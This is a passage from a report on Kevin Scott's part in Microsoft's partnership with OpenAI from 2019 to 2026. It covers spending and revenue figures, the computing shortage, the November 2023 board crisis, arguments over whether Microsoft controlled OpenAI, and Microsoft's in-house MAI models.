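Kash Rangan, who interviewed Scott at the Goldman Sachs conference, asked how dependent Microsoft's AI strategy was on OpenAI. Scott called the partnership one of the most consequential in Microsoft's history and said the company didn't think about it in terms of dependence. He compared it to the PC era, when Microsoft wrote the software, Intel designed the processors and other companies built the computers. He argued that no single company could have done all of that, and that the same was true of AI.

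The comparison describes the division of labour well but understates the risk. Intel didn't sell a rival to Microsoft Office, while OpenAI sells ChatGPT to many of the people Microsoft wants as Copilot users. PC makers could also buy compatible processors from AMD. In 2024 Microsoft had its own small models, called Phi, but Scott told Stratechery that they complemented a frontier model and didn't replace it. He also said that any company building modern AI applications had "better have access to a frontier model". Microsoft got its frontier models mainly from OpenAI, so its strategy was quite dependent on OpenAI, even though Scott preferred a different word.

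Microsoft later reduced that risk by developing its own frontier models, as *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June 2026. A month earlier, Scott had testified in Musk's lawsuit that the partnership was a success. He said he was "very proud of our infrastructure capabilities" and of what Microsoft had enabled OpenAI to do. As an executive of a company Musk was suing, Scott was unlikely to call the partnership a failure. But in 2019 he had promised the board better infrastructure, so infrastructure was a fair standard to judge the partnership by.

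### What Microsoft has spent and earned

Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, gave the spending total and the earliest revenue figure in his May 2026 testimony. Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026) and Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) take the later revenue figures from Microsoft's filings. The amounts cover different periods and measure different things.

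| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 billion spent | To June 2026 | The $13 billion of investment commitments, Azure infrastructure and the cost of hosting OpenAI |
| About $9.5 billion of revenue | To March 2025 | Direct revenue from the partnership |
| More than $30 billion of revenue | 2023 to 2025 | A press estimate that adds Microsoft's Copilot sales to Azure rentals and revenue-share payments |
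| $24.1 billion of revenue | July 2025 to June 2026 | Everything OpenAI paid or owed Microsoft for services and as a share of its revenue |
| About $10 billion of revenue | July to September 2026 | Revenue from Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI |

By June 2026 Microsoft had spent more than $100 billion and booked about $34 billion of direct revenue, plus an unknown amount from April to June 2025. It could still recover the difference, because data centres earn money for years and Microsoft can rent them to other customers. Some of the revenue has to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips, and Microsoft doesn't publish its margin on OpenAI's business.

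Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was almost twice the total Microsoft had ever committed to invest in the company, so most of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors. Much of the early revenue, however, could have been Microsoft's own investment coming back as payments for Azure.

Hood had expected Azure to earn Microsoft far more than the capped return on its investment, and she was right that the Azure business would be large. The $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, more than the company earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. But some of that was OpenAI's revenue share, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the breakdown is unclear.

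So far, though, the investment has done better than the cloud business. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, Nadella told investors that the company had made roughly ten times its money. With a stake worth $135 billion and $13 billion committed, the paper gain was about $122 billion, well over twice the direct revenue Microsoft had reported by September 2026. Hood had compared Azure with a capped return, but the October 2025 agreement removed the cap. Azure may still bring in more, since OpenAI promised in the same agreement to buy another $250 billion of services, which would take more than six years at $10 billion a quarter.

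The revenue also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI in a way that Scott's Intel comparison didn't cover. Yang's *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft's AI business brought in about $34 billion in the year to June 2026. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI would be around 70% of that. In 2024 investors worried that Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its models. By 2026 it could get models elsewhere or train its own, but it would have struggled to replace OpenAI as a customer. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion.

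## Managing the partnership from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI competed for Azure's GPUs with Microsoft's researchers and with products such as Copilot, and Scott was in charge of dividing them up. In 2023 The Verge's podcast *Decoder* introduced him as the executive who controlled Microsoft's entire GPU budget. While Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud, OpenAI couldn't get more GPUs elsewhere, so any cut in its share was likely to cause trouble between the companies.

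The shortage became severe after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Around the end of January 2023, Altman told Nadella that the chatbot had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft's own teams were also short of computing. Testifying in May 2026, Nadella called the decision to invest in OpenAI a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and GeekWire reports that it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI researchers. Nadella set that priority at least as much as Scott did. Scott held the budget, so he presumably had to defend the priority to the teams that lost out, but how he settled particular disputes is still mostly private.

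*The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead* (Albergotti, 2023) describes the doubts Scott faced while OpenAI was training its models. Progress sometimes seemed to slow or stop, and some people thought the project was technically flawed or "a dumb allocation of capital". Scott said that his experience of earlier cycles helped him hold his nerve, and that people without it tend to become too cautious.

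Scott also had to find uses for OpenAI's technology. One of his main contacts there was Mira Murati, who later became its chief technology officer. When OpenAI's models began to complete computer code, Scott and Murati took the idea of a coding tool to Nat Friedman, chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. Executives elsewhere in Microsoft objected that the tool's mistakes would damage the company's reputation, but Friedman overruled them and released it in 2021 as GitHub Copilot.

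### The revenue target and the fear of becoming IBM

By 2022 Microsoft apparently wanted evidence that OpenAI could sell its products. Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people there cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott had said OpenAI had to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as large as $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her the same about "Microsoft's continued investments".

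*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) dates the notes to 30 September 2022 and describes them as a list of complaints about Altman's management, which Murati apparently gave to Altman. She is unlikely to have misreported his words in a document he would read. But the notes are good evidence only of what Altman said, and a chief executive who wants staff to meet a target has an obvious reason to tell them that the investors insist on it. Nadella and Scott probably did ask for some proof of sales, but the exact figure, and the claim that the investment depended on it, come from Altman.

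The target was probably meant to test whether customers would pay at all, since 1% of the proposed investment was too little to show that Microsoft would soon get its money back. About 417,000 people subscribing for a year would have met it at the $20 a month that OpenAI later charged for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing staff and building a business that sold to large companies.

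That created a different problem for Microsoft. GeekWire reports that in April 2022, during preparations for the $10 billion investment, Nadella emailed colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become like IBM in the early PC business, with OpenAI in Microsoft's old position. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers and ended up with more power over the PC industry than IBM. OpenAI would look more like the young Microsoft as it got better at selling its own products.

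Scott later cited the same period to reassure investors who worried about dependence on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development. He therefore wanted rights to whatever OpenAI produced, and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise. Nadella's account is more reliable evidence than Scott's of how Microsoft's leaders saw the risk, because Nadella was under oath and describing his private reasoning.

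In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion total investment. According to a footnote, that figure would rise 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Nadella confirmed these numbers in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

### November 2023 from Scott's side

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. The board had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck". He also reported that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that they would resign.

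At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed an explanation of the firing to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and other recipients including Nadella, Smith and Hood. He was helping Shaw with a timeline and offered "our best understanding", which was that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes the email under a heading that presents it as the real reason for the firing, which is a stronger claim than Scott made.

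Later testimony makes Scott's account look incomplete. Sutskever did give the board a 52-page memo about Altman, but Murati had supplied much of the material, including screenshots. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had strengthened the board's own, which included a pattern of deceit and resistance to oversight. Scott had described a dispute between Altman and the board as one between Altman and a subordinate. He may not have known better. Some of his information came from Murati, and Toner said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team how much she had contributed.

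Smith and Nadella led the plan to hire OpenAI's staff. By Saturday evening Smith had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to take on the whole team. Late on Sunday, Pacific time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", as Robison (2023) reported. More than 750 OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them, and Scott promised on X that Microsoft had jobs for them at matching pay. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

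Scott meanwhile stayed in touch with Murati. Early on Monday she texted him that they were "close to having the board resign". He replied, "For real this time?" She thought so, because Sutskever had signed the employees' letter.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman asked Nadella and Scott what they thought of possible directors for a new board. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud. Nadella testified that he objected to her because of her ties to a company competing with Microsoft in AI, and Scott probably objected for the same reason. The court first released their texts with the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire reported the names in May 2026, after lawyers introduced a fuller version during Nadella's testimony.

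Scott didn't apply that test very carefully. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections with Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Scott also proposed at least six other people, including Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, adding that he was "not really serious". Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

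That evening Altman proposed a three-person board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. None of the people Scott had suggested was on it, or on OpenAI's board in May 2026. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella suggested, did later become a director. Smith considered Summers "too risky", but Summers joined. Microsoft also objected to Greene, who did not join, and its objections may have mattered in her case, although OpenAI could have had its own reasons for passing her over.

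### The charge that Microsoft controlled OpenAI

Musk's lawyers argued that the texts and Microsoft's approval rights together amounted to control. Musk had worried about this for years. In May 2023, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, he texted Altman and others that Microsoft might gain "de facto control over AGI". Microsoft's executives had discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI at a meeting in October 2020, where Nadella said they should consider Musk's view.

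The 2019 agreement required a majority of investors, weighted by how much each had contributed, to approve major decisions such as mergers, dissolution, payments to investors and changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, accepted in May 2026 that the share had at one point been 98%. The increase did not strengthen Microsoft's veto, since any share over half was enough, but it shows how little capital OpenAI had from other investors.

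Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is fairly weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had little reason to submit a request that it expected Microsoft to refuse. The 2025 restructuring shows how Microsoft could benefit from a veto without using it. A large investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing its conversion by the end of the year, and the conversion required Microsoft's approval. OpenAI therefore had to reach an agreement on the size of Microsoft's stake by then.

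Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The lower valuation probably favoured Microsoft, because its old claim on profits was capped at a dollar amount, which would be a larger share of a less valuable company. Smith's $92 billion, for example, would be 52% of a company worth $177 billion but only 26% of one worth $353 billion. The companies agreed on 32.5%, which is between those two figures, though the actual negotiation was surely more complicated.

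Altman's firing is evidence against Microsoft having controlled OpenAI. Wetter said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, and the board removed Altman without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor, which had no more than 15 minutes' notice. Altman had also told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves", though he was trying to placate a critic. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for the advice in the texts and that the board could have ignored it. The texts support his first claim, since Altman asks in them whether a candidate "would be ok with you".

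Still, Altman was back within five days, as Microsoft wanted. Its offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, and the board risked governing a company with almost no staff if it held out. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology, so Nadella was largely right when he said in an interview during the crisis, "We are below them, above them, around them." According to The American Bazaar, he told the court that he had been reassuring customers that their products would keep working, which is a believable motive.

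It is less clear whether Microsoft wanted a formal role. Nadella said publicly that it didn't want a board seat, but Fortune (2023) cited reports that it wanted one once the new directors had enlarged the board. OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer seat instead, which Microsoft gave up in 2024.

Microsoft had a veto over OpenAI's corporate structure and considerable economic leverage, but it didn't choose OpenAI's leaders or run the company. This fell short of control, though Wetter's phrase "no role" understates it. The court never settled the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Scott contributed mainly to Microsoft's informal influence. He helped vet directors and, if Altman's account is right, helped set the condition for more money. Wetter explained the approval rights in testimony, and Nadella and Smith made or prepared the decisions that put the most pressure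 on the board.

### Microsoft's own frontier models

The 2025 and 2026 agreements allowed OpenAI to buy computing elsewhere and Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. The Information reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's remaining revenue-share payments to Microsoft would stop at a total of $38 billion.

Mustafa Suleyman, whom Nadella hired in 2024, leads the group that builds Microsoft's own models. On 15 October 2026 the group announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, a large language model. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data before further training makes it a usable product. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, at a time, so it is much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

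*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained the model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is only 60% more chips than the 10,000 in the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020, although each one is far faster. Nadella had once thought Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. By 2026, Microsoft's own researchers had enough computing power to train a frontier model, as Gates had wanted in 2019.

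Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had used a quarter of the computing power in training. He said Microsoft had been "set free" to pursue its own ambitions. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report in Chinese, adds that he based the comparison on private tests and on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. The partnership had therefore given Microsoft a way to measure its own work against OpenAI's, which is close to what Nadella had wanted when he insisted that Microsoft maintain its expertise. The tests measured how well each model predicted patterns in data, so they are weaker evidence of which would make the better product after further training.

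Hood told investors in July 2026 that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity", since Microsoft keeps more of the revenue when it doesn't have to pay a supplier. Microsoft had released its first group of seven in-house models in June and announced seven more at its Ignite conference in November, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026). They cover coding, cybersecurity, images and speech, among other uses. One of them, MAI Code 2, is for GitHub Copilot, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Scott and Murati had helped create Copilot five years earlier as an outlet for OpenAI's technology.
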